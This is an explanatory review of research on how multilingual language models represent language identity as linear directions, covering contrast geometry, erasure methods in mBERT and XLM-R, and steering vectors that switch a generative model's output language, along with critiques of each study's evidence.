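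The 28 contrasts among eight languages form 378 pairs. In 168 of those pairs (44 per cent), the two contrasts share a language, so their cosine would be 0.5 or −0.5 even if the languages were perfectly independent. Park and colleagues' Llama 2 results fit this pattern. Under the causal inner product, English–French overlaps with French–German and French–Spanish but is nearly orthogonal to German–Spanish. Some of the overlap may come from the word lists, though. If two lists contain the same French words, the average of those words enters both contrasts, and the cosine would be about 0.5 in size even if the unembedding vectors were random.

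Similarity between languages would raise the cosines between some of these directions. If the vectors of two languages in the same family have cosine ρ, and those of languages from different families are orthogonal, the cosine between English–French and English–Spanish rises from 0.5 to (1 + ρ)/2. The cosine between English–French and German–Spanish rises from zero to ρ, because both directions go from a Germanic language to a Romance one. This last pair is nearly orthogonal in Llama 2, which suggests that ρ is small there, at least after whitening.

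### Twenty-eight contrasts in three models

Marinov and colleagues applied the method to four Germanic languages (English, German, Dutch and Swedish) and four Romance ones (French, Spanish, Italian and Portuguese). They used Qwen3-4B, Mistral-7B-v0.3 and Llama-3-8B. For comparison, they added three contrasts unrelated to language, such as male–female.

They first checked that each contrast has a consistent direction by leaving out one word pair, computing the direction from the others, and projecting the left-out pair's difference onto it. They left the pair out because including it would pull the average towards its own difference. For example, thirty differences of equal length, all at right angles to one another, have no direction in common, but each has a cosine of 0.18 with their average.

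Projections of random word pairs centred on zero, while those of translation pairs leaned clearly positive for contrasts such as English–French and German–English. The result for Dutch–Swedish was weaker but still better than chance. The models may separate closely related languages less sharply, but the weaker result could also come from the data. Marinov and colleagues took word pairs among English, German, French and Spanish from a bilingual dictionary, but used Google Translate for the other four languages, including Dutch and Swedish. The models have probably also seen less text in these two languages.

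Most contrasts with no language in common were nearly orthogonal, and the exceptions tended to involve related or poorly represented languages. A sharper test follows from the calculation above. In 72 of the 210 pairs of contrasts that share no language, both contrasts compare a language from one family with a language from the other. Under the simple family model, these 72 pairs should have a cosine of size ρ, and the other 138 should have a cosine of zero. Marinov and colleagues present the values as heatmaps and do not make this comparison.

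The directions also distinguish languages in running text. Marinov and colleagues projected hidden states from French and Spanish Wikipedia passages onto the contrasts. The contrasts involving French or Spanish separated the two sets of passages, while the male–female and German–English contrasts did not. But the Italian–Portuguese contrast also separated them to some extent, which would not happen if the model represented the four languages independently. This is probably the clearest evidence in the paper that related languages share part of their representation.

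Finally, they added the contrast vectors to hidden states. The odds of a word against its translation moved steadily in the expected direction, but control over the generated text remained limited, which they attributed to tokenization and token-by-token generation. The shift in odds is weaker evidence than it may seem, because adding Σ⁻¹a to the final hidden state changes the log-odds of a French word against its English counterpart by aᵀΣ⁻¹(γ(fr) − γ(en)), the same quantity, up to scale, that the projection test measures.

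### Language families as simplices

In *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, Park, Choe and colleagues (2024) extended the theory to categories that contain other categories. They argue that adding a vector for "animal" should make animal words more likely without favouring birds over mammals. The animal vector must then be at right angles to the difference between the bird and mammal vectors. The vectors for the different kinds of animal form the corners of a simplex, which is a triangle for three kinds and a tetrahedron for four.

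If the category is "Germanic" rather than "animal", the theory predicts that four Germanic languages will form a tetrahedron at right angles to a Germanic direction. Marinov and colleagues found roughly this shape for both language families in all three models, with more similar languages closer together.

The shape alone is not much evidence for families. Any four points form a tetrahedron unless they lie in one plane, which four points in thousands of dimensions almost never do. The right angle may be nearly automatic as well. If four language vectors a, b, c and d are orthogonal and equally long, their average satisfies

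¼(a + b + c + d) · (a − b) = ¼(|a|² − |b|²) = 0,

and the same holds for every other edge. A Germanic direction computed from the words of all four languages is likely to be close to this average. Four unrelated languages could therefore pass the same test. It would be more informative to check whether Dutch is closer to Swedish than to Italian.

### Whether whitening creates the right angles

In *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, Golechha, Bushnaq and colleagues argue that this geometry appears almost everywhere after whitening. They ran the 2024 paper's code on nonsense categories, such as one containing "toaster", "penguin" and "jelly", and still found simplices and near-right angles. Animal categories produced the same geometry even with a random, untrained unembedding. Words for joy were nearly orthogonal to sadness, although we would expect opposites to point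 in opposite directions.

They attribute this to whitening, which makes the token vectors as close to mutually orthogonal as it can. If a model had at least as many dimensions as tokens, whitening would make every token vector orthogonal to every other, and any invented hierarchy would fit the theory exactly. Gemma 2B has 2,048 dimensions for about 256,000 tokens, so its token vectors cannot all be exactly orthogonal, but even random directions are nearly orthogonal in that many dimensions.

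Park and colleagues (2024) ran two controls that partly address this. They test whether a parent category's vector is orthogonal to the difference between the child's vector and the parent's. Unrelated vectors fail this test, because if the child's vector is orthogonal to the parent's, subtracting the parent's leaves a difference that points partly away from it. The first control replaced the parent with a random one, and it failed as expected. The second shuffled the unembeddings among words, and it passed at first because the parent category includes the child's words. When Park and colleagues estimated each category's vector from an independently drawn 70 per cent of its words, the shuffled unembeddings failed and the real ones still passed. This supports the hierarchy of word meanings in Gemma, but Marinov and colleagues describe no such control for language families.

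Marinov and colleagues accept that whitening in high dimensions can produce near-right angles. They reply that the exceptions follow known relationships between languages, which noise would not do. That is reasonable, but it means the exceptions are evidence of similarity, while the near-right angles are still only weak evidence of separability. The leave-one-out test is more convincing, because random unembeddings would give projections around zero.

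Whitening might also hide real similarity, as it seems to for joy and sadness. *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* (Nava and Wyart, 2026) builds on the finding that words close together in a hierarchy of meanings tend to occur near each other in text. It proves that, for an idealised hierarchy, the highest-variance directions therefore separate broad branches, such as plants and animals, while lower-variance directions separate finer ones. The same pattern appears in Gemma 2B's unembedding. The paper did not study languages, but if language families behave the same way, the inverse covariance would shrink the directions that separate families more than those that separate languages within a family. The near-right angle between the English–French and German–Spanish directions could then understate how much related languages have in common.

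### Imperfect word pairs

The method also assumes that a word and its translation differ only in language. Park and colleagues had to discard words that the model splits into several tokens, such as "princess". They could not fix the opposite problem, where one token is both a whole word and part of unrelated words. The tokens for the French words "bas" and "est" also begin "basalt" and "estuary", which they say adds a lot of noise.

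Contrasts between languages can also reflect spelling conventions. German capitalises all nouns, so a contrast between German and English is partly a contrast between upper and lower case. In Llama 2, the direction for capitalisation overlapped with every language contrast tested except French–Spanish, perhaps because French and Spanish have similar capitalisation rules.

Marinov and colleagues call translations a practical proxy for ideal counterfactuals and argue that results this consistent across contrasts and models are unlikely to come from the word lists alone. But the lists for all three models came from the same sources, so a flaw in them could affect the results for every model. The researchers suggest using texts with the same content in every language instead.

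### Vectors from parallel texts

*Language Steering for Multilingual In-Context Learning* (Kirtane and Huang, 2026) uses translated questions and answers to compute the shift from English to each of 19 languages at one layer. This method doesn't require dictionary pairs or whitening. The vectors cluster by language family, grammatical type and script. The cosine distance (one minus the cosine) is only 0.024 between the Hindi and Urdu vectors, and 0.027 between the Catalan and Galician vectors.

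Because every vector starts from English, even fully independent languages would be 0.5 apart rather than 1. Hindi and Urdu are only 0.024 apart. If all the language vectors have length 1 before English is subtracted, and English is orthogonal to the other two, then (1 + ρ)/2 = 0.976, where ρ is the cosine similarity between the original Hindi and Urdu vectors. This gives ρ = 0.95, which is too high if the English vector is longer than the others. Shared spelling is an unlikely explanation for the similarity, since the two languages use different scripts.

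Kirtane and Huang also tested whether one language's vector works in place of another's. They gave Llama 3.1 8B worked examples in English, followed by a maths problem in one of 12 other languages, and added a vector to the model's hidden states. Average accuracy was 61.0 per cent without a vector, 65.9 per cent with the vector of the problem's own language, 63.6 per cent with that of the nearest other language, 62.1 per cent with that of the farthest, and 62.4 per cent with random vectors. Judging by the scores, there were 84 problems per language, so the nearest language's vector beat a random one by only about 12 answers in 1,008. The nearest language in the set was sometimes a distant one, such as Swahili for Basque.

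*Similarity All The Way Up* (2026) extends the comparison to 38 Indo-European languages in 12 models. For each model, it builds a similarity tree from the distribution of each language's hidden states, not just the mean, and compares it with a reference tree of the languages. Marinov and colleagues' eight languages all use the Latin alphabet, whereas this sample includes Greek, Armenian and nine Indo-Aryan languages.

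## Moving a word towards another language in masked language models

Adding the English–French shift to the hidden state of "girl" might make a model predict the translation, "fille", or an unrelated French word such as "la" or "est". Chang and colleagues' vocabulary experiment with XLM-R counted both outcomes as successes. Three other groups, working on mBERT and XLM-R between 2020 and 2023, examined whether the word keeps its meaning when the language changes. More recent work adds similar vectors to generative models.

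Masked language models score every token in the vocabulary at every position, even where the input token is visible. The top prediction for a visible token is usually the token itself. This makes it easy to test whether shifting the token's hidden state towards another language changes the top prediction to a translation.

### Adding the difference between two language means

Liu, Hsu and colleagues (2020), in *A Study of Cross-Lingual Ability and Language-specific Information in Multilingual BERT*, fed mBERT English sentences with no tokens hidden. At one layer, they changed the hidden state h of every token to

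h + α(μ(fr) − μ(en)),

where μ(en) and μ(fr) are the language means at that layer and the scale α is 1, 2 or 3. They let the remaining layers run as usual and took the highest-scoring token at each position.

One input was "The girl that can help me is all the way across town." With a shift towards French at layer 10 and a scale of 1, only function words changed, and the output included "girl qui can help me est all la way across town". At a scale of 2, "across" became "dans" and "can" became "de", but "girl" was still in English. At a scale of 3, the output was mostly commas. The shift towards Chinese did better with content words. At a scale of 1, it turned "girl" into 孩 (child), "town" into 市 (city) and "me" into 我 (me), but at a scale of 3, the output was mostly punctuation, the particle 的 and 他 (he).

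The table shows results at layer 10 for four target languages, from a follow-up paper, *Looking for Clues of Language in Multilingual BERT to Improve Cross-lingual Generalization* (Liu, Hsu and colleagues, 2020). The conversion rate is the percentage of predicted tokens that belong to the target language, leaving out tokens that occur in both that language and English. BLEU-1 is roughly the percentage of predicted tokens that also occur in a human translation.

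| | Converted, α = 1 | α = 2 | α = 3 | BLEU-1, α = 1 | α = 2 | α = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 47.8 | 90.0 | 99.5 | 15.3 | 21.5 | 16.0 |
| French | 41.7 | 75.7 | 96.3 | 8.5 | 10.2 | 10.7 |
| Greek | 62.1 | 99.1 | 100 | 7.9 | 14.9 | 19.1 |
| Swahili | 15.3 | 97.4 | 100 | 8.0 | 7.2 | 7.2 |

Swahili most clearly shows the difference between changing language and translating. Conversion rose from 15 to 100 per cent, while BLEU-1 fell slightly. BLEU-1 also gives credit for full stops and common function words, so even these low scores may overstate how many content words the shift translated. In the first paper, Liu and colleagues tried every layer and all three scales and reported the best score for each language pair. Ten of the 12 pairs still scored below 13, and Liu and colleagues called the translation quality "not acceptable". The change of language was quite specific,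 though, because mBERT predicted no tokens from third languages as they raised the scale from zero.

If the additive model held exactly, a scale of 1 would be enough. More than half of the tokens stayed English at this scale, which suggests that the remainder is large. A larger scale makes up for this, but it has a drawback that is easiest to see when the shift is applied at the very end of the model. There, the shift changes a given token's score by the same amount at every position, so the original word matters less as α grows. Suppose that "girl", "fille" and "la" start with scores of 10, 7 and 2 at the position of "girl", and that each unit of α adds −1, 1 and 3. The highest-scoring word is then "girl" at α = 1, "fille" at α = 2 and "la" at α = 3.

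| | girl | fille | la |
|---|---|---|---|
| α = 1 | 9 | 8 | 5 |
| α = 2 | 8 | 9 | 8 |
| α = 3 | 7 | 10 | 11 |

At a scale of 1 the output is still "girl", at 2 it is "fille", and at 3 it is "la". The right scale depends on how far ahead the English word starts, so no single scale suits every word. This explanation is an inference, since a shift at layer 10 still has to pass through two more layers. The explanation does fit the rows of commas and 的.

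Smaller shifts seem to do little harm to meaning. Liu and colleagues trained mBERT on English examples to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. They then shifted test sentences in 11 other languages at the sixth layer, to make up for the difference from English. Average accuracy rose from 61.8 to 62.2 per cent, using a scale between 0.2 and 2 tuned for each language. The task depends on meaning, so the shift can't have damaged the meaning much. But accuracy was almost as high without the shift, so the later layers evidently handle most of the difference between languages.

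### Erasing language one direction at a time

Gonen, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *It's not Greek to mBERT*, tried removing the language from hidden states instead of replacing it. They used iterative nullspace projection, a method from *Null It Out* (2020), which works as follows:

1. Train a linear classifier to identify the language of a hidden state.
2. Delete the part of every hidden state that lies along the direction the classifier uses. For a direction w of length 1, this changes x to x − (w · x)w.
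3. Train a new classifier on the altered hidden states and repeat.

In the first toy grid from the introduction, one round is enough. The classifier uses the third coordinate, and deleting it puts English dog and French dog at the same point, (2, 0, 0). In real hidden states, a new classifier can often find another direction that partly separates the languages, so the method needs more rounds. Each new direction is at right angles to all the earlier ones.

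Gonen and colleagues ran 20 rounds of erasure on tokens from 15 languages, once for mBERT's last hidden states and once for its unembedding vectors. A classifier for 15 languages can use up to 15 directions, so 20 rounds could delete as many as 300 of the 768 dimensions. They then looked at mBERT's predictions for 6,000 visible words in English sentences. Erasing language from both the hidden states and the unembedding vectors cut the share of English tokens among the top 10 predictions from 78 to 41 per cent. Among first-ranked predictions, the share of English tokens fell only from 92 to 87 per cent, presumably because the first-ranked prediction was usually still the input word.

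With so many dimensions erased, the foreign words might have been unrelated to the input word. To check, Gonen and colleagues compared the input word with the 10 predictions, using a separate set of multilingual word vectors. The average cosine was 0.471 before the erasure and 0.438 after it. Even if the input word itself is among the 10 both times, adding 0.1 to each average, the average for the other nine falls only slightly, from 0.41 to 0.38.

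For "mother", the original top 10 already included "madre", "mutter" and "moeder", along with "father", "mary" and "the". After the erasure, "father", "mary" and "the" were gone, and the Russian and Greek words for mother had appeared. Apparently, many translations already rank near the top, and erasing language information removes part of what keeps them from ranking higher.

### Three ways to find a translation

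Gonen and colleagues also tested translation directly, on 2,851 pairs of an English word and its translation into one of 11 languages. Both words had to be single tokens, which left 452 pairs for Spanish but only 42 for Korean. They compared three methods:

- The simplest takes the English word's unembedding vector and finds the tokens with the most similar vectors.
- The second first subtracts the average unembedding vector of English and adds that of the target language. This is a language shift like Liu's with a scale of 1, but applied to the vocabulary and not to hidden states.
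- The third asks the model, by giving it a sentence such as "The word 'dog' in French is:" followed by a hidden token.

The table shows how often the correct translation came first, in the top 10 and in the top 100, in per cent.

| | First | Top 10 | Top 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest vectors | 3.6 | 24.4 | 57.5 |
| Language shift | 10.5 | 46.3 | 73.7 |
| Asking the model | 44.9 | 70.3 | 84.5 |

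The shift nearly doubled the share of translations in the top 10, so a fixed vector helps to translate a word as well as change its language. But the translation rarely came first, and asking the model for it put it first four times as often. The shift put the translation in the top 10 for 49 per cent of nouns and 32 per cent of verbs. (Gonen and colleagues label these figures as results of asking the model, but they are consistent only with the overall averages for the shift.) Mathewson found a similar gap in NLLB-200, where verbs agreed less well across languages than most nouns.

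Gonen and colleagues conclude from the difference between the last two rows that mBERT stores most of its knowledge of translations non-linearly. That is one possible explanation, but the two methods differ in more than linearity. The shift uses only the vocabulary's vectors, while a question runs through all 12 layers, which can combine the English word with the name of the target language. So some of the knowledge may be in the layers rather than the vectors.

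A fixed shift is also the most limited of linear methods. When Libovický and colleagues matched mBERT's sentence vectors, a general linear map removed nearly all the errors that centring had left. Such a map might also find many of the word translations that the shift misses. Still, the result shows that mBERT can translate many words that a fixed shift can't. The 45 per cent figure is probably an underestimate, because success depends heavily on the wording of the question. Gonen and colleagues tried seven versions, and three failed completely.

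### Pushing a hidden word across the boundary

In *Counterfactual Interventions Reveal the Causal Effect of Relative Clause Representations*, Ravfogel, Prasad and colleagues (2021) turned iterative nullspace projection into AlterRep, a method for changing a feature. They used it to test whether BERT, an English model with the same design as mBERT, relies on the boundaries of relative clauses when it chooses between "is" and "are". Every layer encoded the boundaries, but only changes to them in the middle layers affected the choice as English grammar would predict.

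To push a hidden state h towards French, the method first splits it into the part that survives the erasure, h(N), and its components along the classifier directions w₁, w₂ and so on. If each direction has length 1 and points towards French, the new hidden state is

h′ = h(N) + α Σ |wᵢ · h| wᵢ.

Taking the absolute value flips every component on the English side to the French side and leaves the others where they are. With α = 1, the result is a mirror image, so English dog in the first toy grid moves from (2, 0, 1) to (2, 0, −1), which is exactly French dog. With α = 3, it moves to (2, 0, −3), three times as far from the boundary as any French word.

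Unlike a language shift, the size of this push depends on the token. With α = 3, a component of −2 becomes 6, a change of 8, while a component of −0.1 becomes 0.3, a change of 0.4. A hidden state that is only weakly English therefore moves less towards French.

Srinivasan, Govindarajan and Mahowald (2023), in *Counterfactually Probing Language Identity in Multilingual Models*, applied the method to the last layer of mBERT and the smaller XLM-R, with α = 3. They paired English with each of Spanish, Finnish, Hindi and Korean. For each pair, they masked one word in each of about 200 to 250 sentences per language and pushed the hidden state at that position towards the other language. For example, they would mask "cherry" in "I ate a cherry", push towards Spanish, and measure how the probabilities changed for "cherry", its translation "cereza", random English words, random Spanish words such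 as "lápiz" (pencil), and a word from a third language.

The push clearly changed the language of mBERT's predictions. In nearly all cases, words of the original language became less likely and words of the new language more likely. The probabilities of words from a third language changed little, and fell slightly more often than they rose. But translations had no clear advantage over random words of the new language, as both became more likely in 98 per cent of cases. (A table in the paper has ambiguous row labels, so the figures might instead be 98 and 93 per cent, which is still a small difference.) Percentages this close to 100 can't show whether one word rose further than another, but Srinivasan and colleagues say that the average changes in log-probability follow a similar pattern.

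Srinivasan and colleagues got similar results with factual statements in English, Hindi and Korean, where the hidden word was the answer. Pushing English sentences further towards English didn't help either. In mBERT, the correct word became more likely in only 54 per cent of cases, against 77 per cent for random English words, though the correct word was often already very likely. They conclude that the push moves the model towards words that are generally common in a language, and they found no evidence that it translates.

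### Why erasing language broke XLM-R

For XLM-R, a classifier could still identify the language until about the 32nd round of erasure, and by then the model's predictions were gibberish. Srinivasan and colleagues therefore ran only four rounds on both models in the main experiment, which kept the predictions mostly intact but left some language information in the hidden states.

This might mean that XLM-R can't predict words without information about the language. Some dependence of that kind would be natural in the last layer, where the model has to predict a word in the right language. The number of dimensions lost can't fully explain the result. With two languages, each round deletes one direction, so 32 rounds delete 32 of the 768 dimensions, whereas Chang and colleagues deleted more than half of XLM-R's dimensions with little harm by keeping those with the most variance. The 32 directions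 must therefore include some that are very important for the predictions.

But they may matter for reasons unrelated to language. A small grid shows how the erasure can accidentally delete meaning.

| | English | French |
|---|---|---|
| dog | (0, 1) | (2, −1) |
| cat | (6, 1) | (8, −1) |

The language shift is exactly (2, −2) for both words. Srinivasan and colleagues used support vector machines, which find the widest gap between two groups. Here the widest gap is along the second coordinate, so the first round deletes it. This leaves the English words at 0 and 6 on a line, and the French words at 2 and 8. A new classifier can still classify three of the four words correctly, so the second round deletes the first coordinate too, which removes the difference between dog and cat. Deleting only the direction of the language shift would have put each word at the same point as its translation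 and kept dog and cat apart.

Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues (2022), in *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush*, found something similar when they removed gender from English word vectors. Deleting the difference between the class means once stopped linear classifiers from detecting gender, while iterative nullspace projection needed 10 to 15 rounds. Adding random projections after the single deletion reproduced the other effects of iterative nullspace projection, which suggests that many of that method's rounds act like random damage.

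Theory gives a reason to expect the shorter method to work. *LEACE* (2023) proves that a linear classifier gains nothing from its input once the class means are equal, which generalises the point about centring. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) explains that the LEACE erasure method needs to delete at most one direction to remove a feature with two values, provided one measures directions after whitening. By that standard, 32 rounds is far more than necessary, and the collapse of XLM-R is weak evidence that its predictions depend on language.

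The training data may have added to the damage. In the main experiment, the English sentences came from an English–Hindi corpus, the Spanish and Finnish ones from the European Parliament, and the Korean ones from the web. A classifier could therefore separate English from Spanish partly by topic and style, and the erasure would remove that information too. In the experiment with factual statements, Srinivasan and colleagues trained the classifiers on sentences from one corpus, replacing 30 per cent of the words with dictionary translations. The models then still worked well enough for the researchers to use 16 rounds of erasure. They don't settle why, but a plausible reason is that the language directions were less mixed with topic and style.

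### Whether the results conflict

Gonen and colleagues found that changing the language component of a word often brings its translation near the top of the ranking, while Srinivasan and colleagues found no sign of translation. The two groups measured different things, so both findings can be true.

Gonen and colleagues measured where the translation ranked after the change, while Srinivasan and colleagues measured how much its probability rose. Suppose that "cherry", "cereza" and "lápiz" start with scores of 8, 5 and 1, and that a push towards Spanish subtracts 4 from the score of every English word and adds 4 to the score of every Spanish one. The scores become 4, 9 and 5. "Cereza" and "lápiz" rise equally, but "cereza" becomes the top prediction because it started higher than "lápiz". A vector that changed only the language would have this effect, so equal rises are not evidence against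 a separation of language and meaning. This interpretation is an inference that neither group tested.

Pushing a masked language model's predictions towards another language doesn't always translate them. Srinivasan and colleagues give the example "One day while Cat was wandering about, he came to a", followed by a hidden word. The top predictions were originally "friend", "house", "dream" and "room". After a push towards Spanish, they were "coma", "car", "man", "la", "son", "del" and "más", none of which translates the original ones. At least in this case, common Spanish words ranked above the translations.

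The size of the push may be the cause. Liu's outputs also turned into common words at a scale of 3, and flipping and tripling a component can produce a hidden state that no ordinary text would. *MANCE* (2026) offers some indirect support. It finds that restricting erasures to keep hidden states close to natural ones makes them more precise in a wide range of settings.

Another difference is that Gonen and Liu shifted visible words, whereas Srinivasan and colleagues shifted masked ones. The hidden state of a visible "cherry" encodes a cherry, but that of a masked word after "I ate a" may encode little more than something edible. The translation then has a smaller advantage over other Spanish words, which a strong shift can more easily erase. This difference probably matters, but that is also an inference.

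Xu, Li and Xiong (2023), in *Language Representation Projection*, provide some evidence that shifting hidden states towards another language can preserve the information needed to predict a masked word. They had mBERT complete factual statements in many languages, shifting the hidden states to English at one layer and back to the original language at a later one. Average accuracy rose from 20.0 to 20.6 per cent. But the second shift may have undone errors from the first, and the experiment didn't test whether the model would have given the right answer in English.

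Where the change is made probably matters less. Gonen's translation test used unembedding vectors, which don't depend on context, and Srinivasan's used the last hidden states. But Liu's shift translated some words from hidden states at layer 10, and Gonen's erasure produced translations when it altered both the last hidden states and the unembedding vectors. So hidden states can evidently support some translation when the word is visible.

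The direction of the change could matter more. In the last grid, the mirror image of English dog (0, 1) is (0, −1), which is 2 away from French dog, while the language shift moves English dog exactly to French dog. The classifier's direction separates the languages, but it may not lead from a word to its translation. Haghighatkhah and colleagues' results make this plausible, but they concern gender in word vectors, not language in mBERT or XLM-R.

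One could separate these explanations by applying both a language shift and a mirror image to the same sentences, at several scales, with the word visible and then hidden. The useful measure would be the rank of "cereza" among Spanish words only, since raising the scores of all Spanish words equally can't change it.

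## Switching the output language of text-generating models with an added vector

Generative models are a harder test of a language shift than masked language models. When Liu and colleagues shifted mBERT's hidden states, the model predicted the word at each position independently, and the results did not have to form a sentence. A generative model bases each new word on the ones it has already written, so steering it into French should produce a whole French answer with content that can be checked.

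### Answers in the wrong language

Researchers are interested in steering partly because models sometimes answer wholly or partly in a language the user did not want. *Understanding and Mitigating Language Confusion in LLMs* (Marchisio, Ko and colleagues, 2024) named this problem language confusion. The paper's main measure, the line-level pass rate, is the percentage of responses in which every line is in the right language. When the prompt was in the same language as the desired answer, Llama 3 70B scored only 46 per cent, while Llama 3.1 70B scored 99 per cent. Llama 3.1 70B scored only 81 per cent when an English prompt asked for an answer in another language.

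Large commercial models still make this mistake, but less often. In a test on languages that don't use the Latin alphabet, *Language Confusion Gate* (2025) found stray Latin text in 0.67 per cent of responses from GPT-5 and 0.35 per cent of those from Claude Sonnet 4.

A model can answer in the wrong language and still be correct. *Output Language Confusion under Multilingual Prompt Contamination* (2026) added distracting Hindi text to questions for Llama 3.1 8B. Of the questions the model had answered correctly without this text, it now answered 148 in the wrong script, and 120 of those answers were still correct in meaning. Steering tries to change the output language deliberately while preserving the meaning.

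### Building the vector from parallel text

Sterz, Schmidt and colleagues (2025), in *ReCoVeR the Target Language*, built their vectors from FLORES-200, a set of sentences translated into 200 languages. Their method, ReCoVeR, works as follows:

1. Run the model on the sentences in each language and average the hidden states at each layer, leaving out the token that marks the start of the text. This gives a language mean μ(l) for every language l and layer.
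2. Average the language means to get μ̄, and subtract it to get the language vector v(l) = μ(l) − μ̄.
3. While the model runs, add a scaled vector to the hidden state h of every token except the first, at every layer. To get a French answer to an English prompt, the new hidden state is

h′ = h + α (v(fr) − v(en)) / |v(fr) − v(en)|.

The numerator is the language shift from English to French, and dividing by its length makes α the length of the added vector. If the prompt is already in French, there is no other language to move away from, so the method adds α v(fr)/|v(fr)| instead. In some settings it also rescales the new hidden state to the length of the original.

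Parallel text matters because a language mean contains the average content of the text behind it. In the additive model, the mean is

μ(l) = m + (average concept component) + v(l).

If every language has the same sentences, the average concept component is the same in every mean, so subtracting one mean from another removes it. But if the English texts are mostly about dogs and the French ones mostly about cats, the language shift also includes some of the difference between dogs and cats.

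The first toy grid from the introduction shows how much unequal word proportions can change the shift. Suppose two-thirds of the English words but only one-third of the French words mean "dog". The English mean is then (4/3, 2/3, 1) and the French mean is (2/3, 4/3, −1), so the shift is (−2/3, 2/3, −2) instead of (0, 0, −2). Adding it to English dog gives (4/3, 2/3, −1), which has the right third coordinate for French but lies a third of the way from French dog to French cat.

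Anything that differs consistently between a text and its translation, such as script, formality or the number of tokens per word, becomes part of the language vector.

### What ReCoVeR changes and what it costs

Sterz and colleagues tested ReCoVeR on Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 2 2B. On Marchisio's benchmark, which checks only the language of the output, models must answer English prompts in 14 other languages. ReCoVeR raised the pass rate from 91.0 to 97.9 per cent for Llama, from 92.3 to 95.2 for Qwen and from 81.8 to 94.5 for Gemma.

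MultiQ, a set of factual questions, also tests whether the answers are correct. The prompts were in seven languages other than English, and each asked for an answer in a different language. The table gives percentages.

| | Right language, before | Right language, steered | Correct and in right language, before | Correct and in right language, steered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 33.1 | 93.7 | 16.6 | 25.4 |
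| Qwen 2.5 7B | 58.0 | 88.1 | 27.8 | 32.1 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 35.7 | 76.1 | 17.9 | 27.4 |

Sterz and colleagues conclude that the method reduces confusion while largely preserving task performance. But they count an answer as accurate only if both its language and its content are right, so accuracy can rise even if steering damages the content. Dividing accuracy by the share of answers in the right language gives a rough estimate of how often those answers were correct. With steering, this estimate fell from 50 to 27 per cent for Llama, from 48 to 36 for Qwen and from 50 to 36 for Gemma.

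Some of that fall may be a selection effect, because the questions answered in the right language without steering may have been easier. But Llama's French answers suggest a real loss. Steering raised the share of answers in French from 33 to 97 per cent, but the share that were both French and correct rose only from 24 to 28 per cent. A trained version of the method reached 50 per cent correct with nearly the same share in French, so Llama could answer many more of these questions correctly.

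The trained version adds a small correction computed from the hidden state and the two language vectors. Because the correction depends on the hidden state, it can supply some of the interaction that a fixed shift misses. This could explain its better accuracy, but so could its training on 4,400 prompts and responses, which may have made the models better at answering questions in general. Gemma's accuracy rose from 38.5 to 47.4 per cent even when the question and answer were in the same language.

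In that same-language setting, adding the untrained vector lowered Llama's accuracy from 64.4 to 61.3 per cent and its pass rate from 94.5 to 93.8. A French hidden state already contains the French language vector, so adding more of it may push the hidden state outside the normal range for French text. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, accuracy changed by at most 0.4 points. This shows that steering did little harm to Llama's understanding of the questions, but the test doesn't measure the effect on written answers, because Llama had to output only the letter of an option.

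In one example, the content changed along with the language. A German prompt told Llama to name the star closest to Earth in French. Without steering, the model answered in German that it was Proxima Centauri. With steering, it answered in slightly faulty French that it was the Sun. The steered answer is correct, but a vector that changed only the language would have given "Proxima Centauri" in a French sentence.

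In most of these tests, the prompt also named the target language, so the vector only reinforced that instruction. Sterz and colleagues repeated some tests without the instruction. For Llama and Gemma, the vector alone selected the language more reliably than the instruction alone, although this required a vector strength of 4 in Gemma.

### Thirty-two languages in CLaS-Bench

*CLaS-Bench* (2026) compares several steering methods and measures language and content separately. It has 70 open questions, such as how to develop critical thinking, in 32 languages. For each target language, a model answers all 2,240 versions. The benchmark records the share F of answers in the target language and the average relevance R of all answers. Another model, Qwen3-8B, measures R by giving each answer 0, 1 or 2 points for relevance and coherence, regardless of its language. The steering score is the harmonic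 mean, 2FR/(F + R), which is low if either F or R is low. For example, steering Llama 3.1 8B towards Tibetan gave F = 4.5 per cent and R = 79.1 per cent, for a score of 8.5.

The table shows percentages averaged over the 32 target languages. "Mean difference" adds a language shift at one layer. "Neurons" raises the activity of individual units that respond mainly to the target language, and "sparse autoencoder" adds the shift after a separate network rewrites the hidden state as a combination of features. "Classifier" adds the direction that a linear classifier uses to recognise the target language, and "instruction" adds a request such as "Respond in German" to the prompt.

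| | Llama: score | F | R | Aya: score | F | R |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean difference | 84.5 | 83.5 | 85.5 | 83.1 | 80.7 | 92.1 |
| Neurons | 80.1 | 80.2 | 80.0 | 84.2 | 91.3 | 82.1 |
| Instruction | 67.7 | 54.8 | 88.5 | 90.2 | 94.7 | 87.5 |
| Classifier | 48.6 | 34.0 | 85.2 | 15.0 | 8.6 | 93.8 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 42.3 | 29.5 | 74.3 | – | – | – |

The mean difference did best on Llama 3.1 8B, but on Aya Expanse 8B, a model built for multilingual use, a plain instruction scored seven points higher. Instructions scored low on Llama because it did not follow many of them. When instructed to respond in English, it did so only 3.7 per cent of the time, barely more than the 3.1 per cent of questions that were already in English.

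Relevance is hard to interpret when a method rarely changes the language. Aya's answers were 93.8 per cent relevant with the classifier direction, but only because it barely changed them. A fairer comparison uses French, Hindi, Korean and Dutch, the four languages in which both the instruction and the mean difference switched at least 99 per cent of Aya's answers. In these languages, relevance was only 1.2 to 2.0 points lower with the mean difference than with the instruction. This is probably the best evidence in the benchmark that a fixed shift can change the language and keep the topic. However, the judge's scale is coarse, and an answer can be relevant and coherent without being correct.

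The mean difference scored above 90 for 19 of the 32 languages on Llama, led by Chinese (97.6), Russian (97.0) and Vietnamese (96.9). It did worst on Tibetan (8.5), Maltese (15.6) and Georgian (32.9). Poor knowledge of Georgian doesn't seem to explain its low score, since 92 per cent of Llama's answers were in Georgian when the prompt asked for it, against 21 per cent with the vector. The benchmark used one layer and one strength for all languages, which may have suited Georgian badly.

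Its vectors also came from non-parallel web text, with 10 million tokens per language. If the Georgian web covers different subjects from the English web, using more text won't average out those differences. The high scores for other languages suggest that such differences are small compared with the difference in language, or at least too small for the relevance judge to detect.

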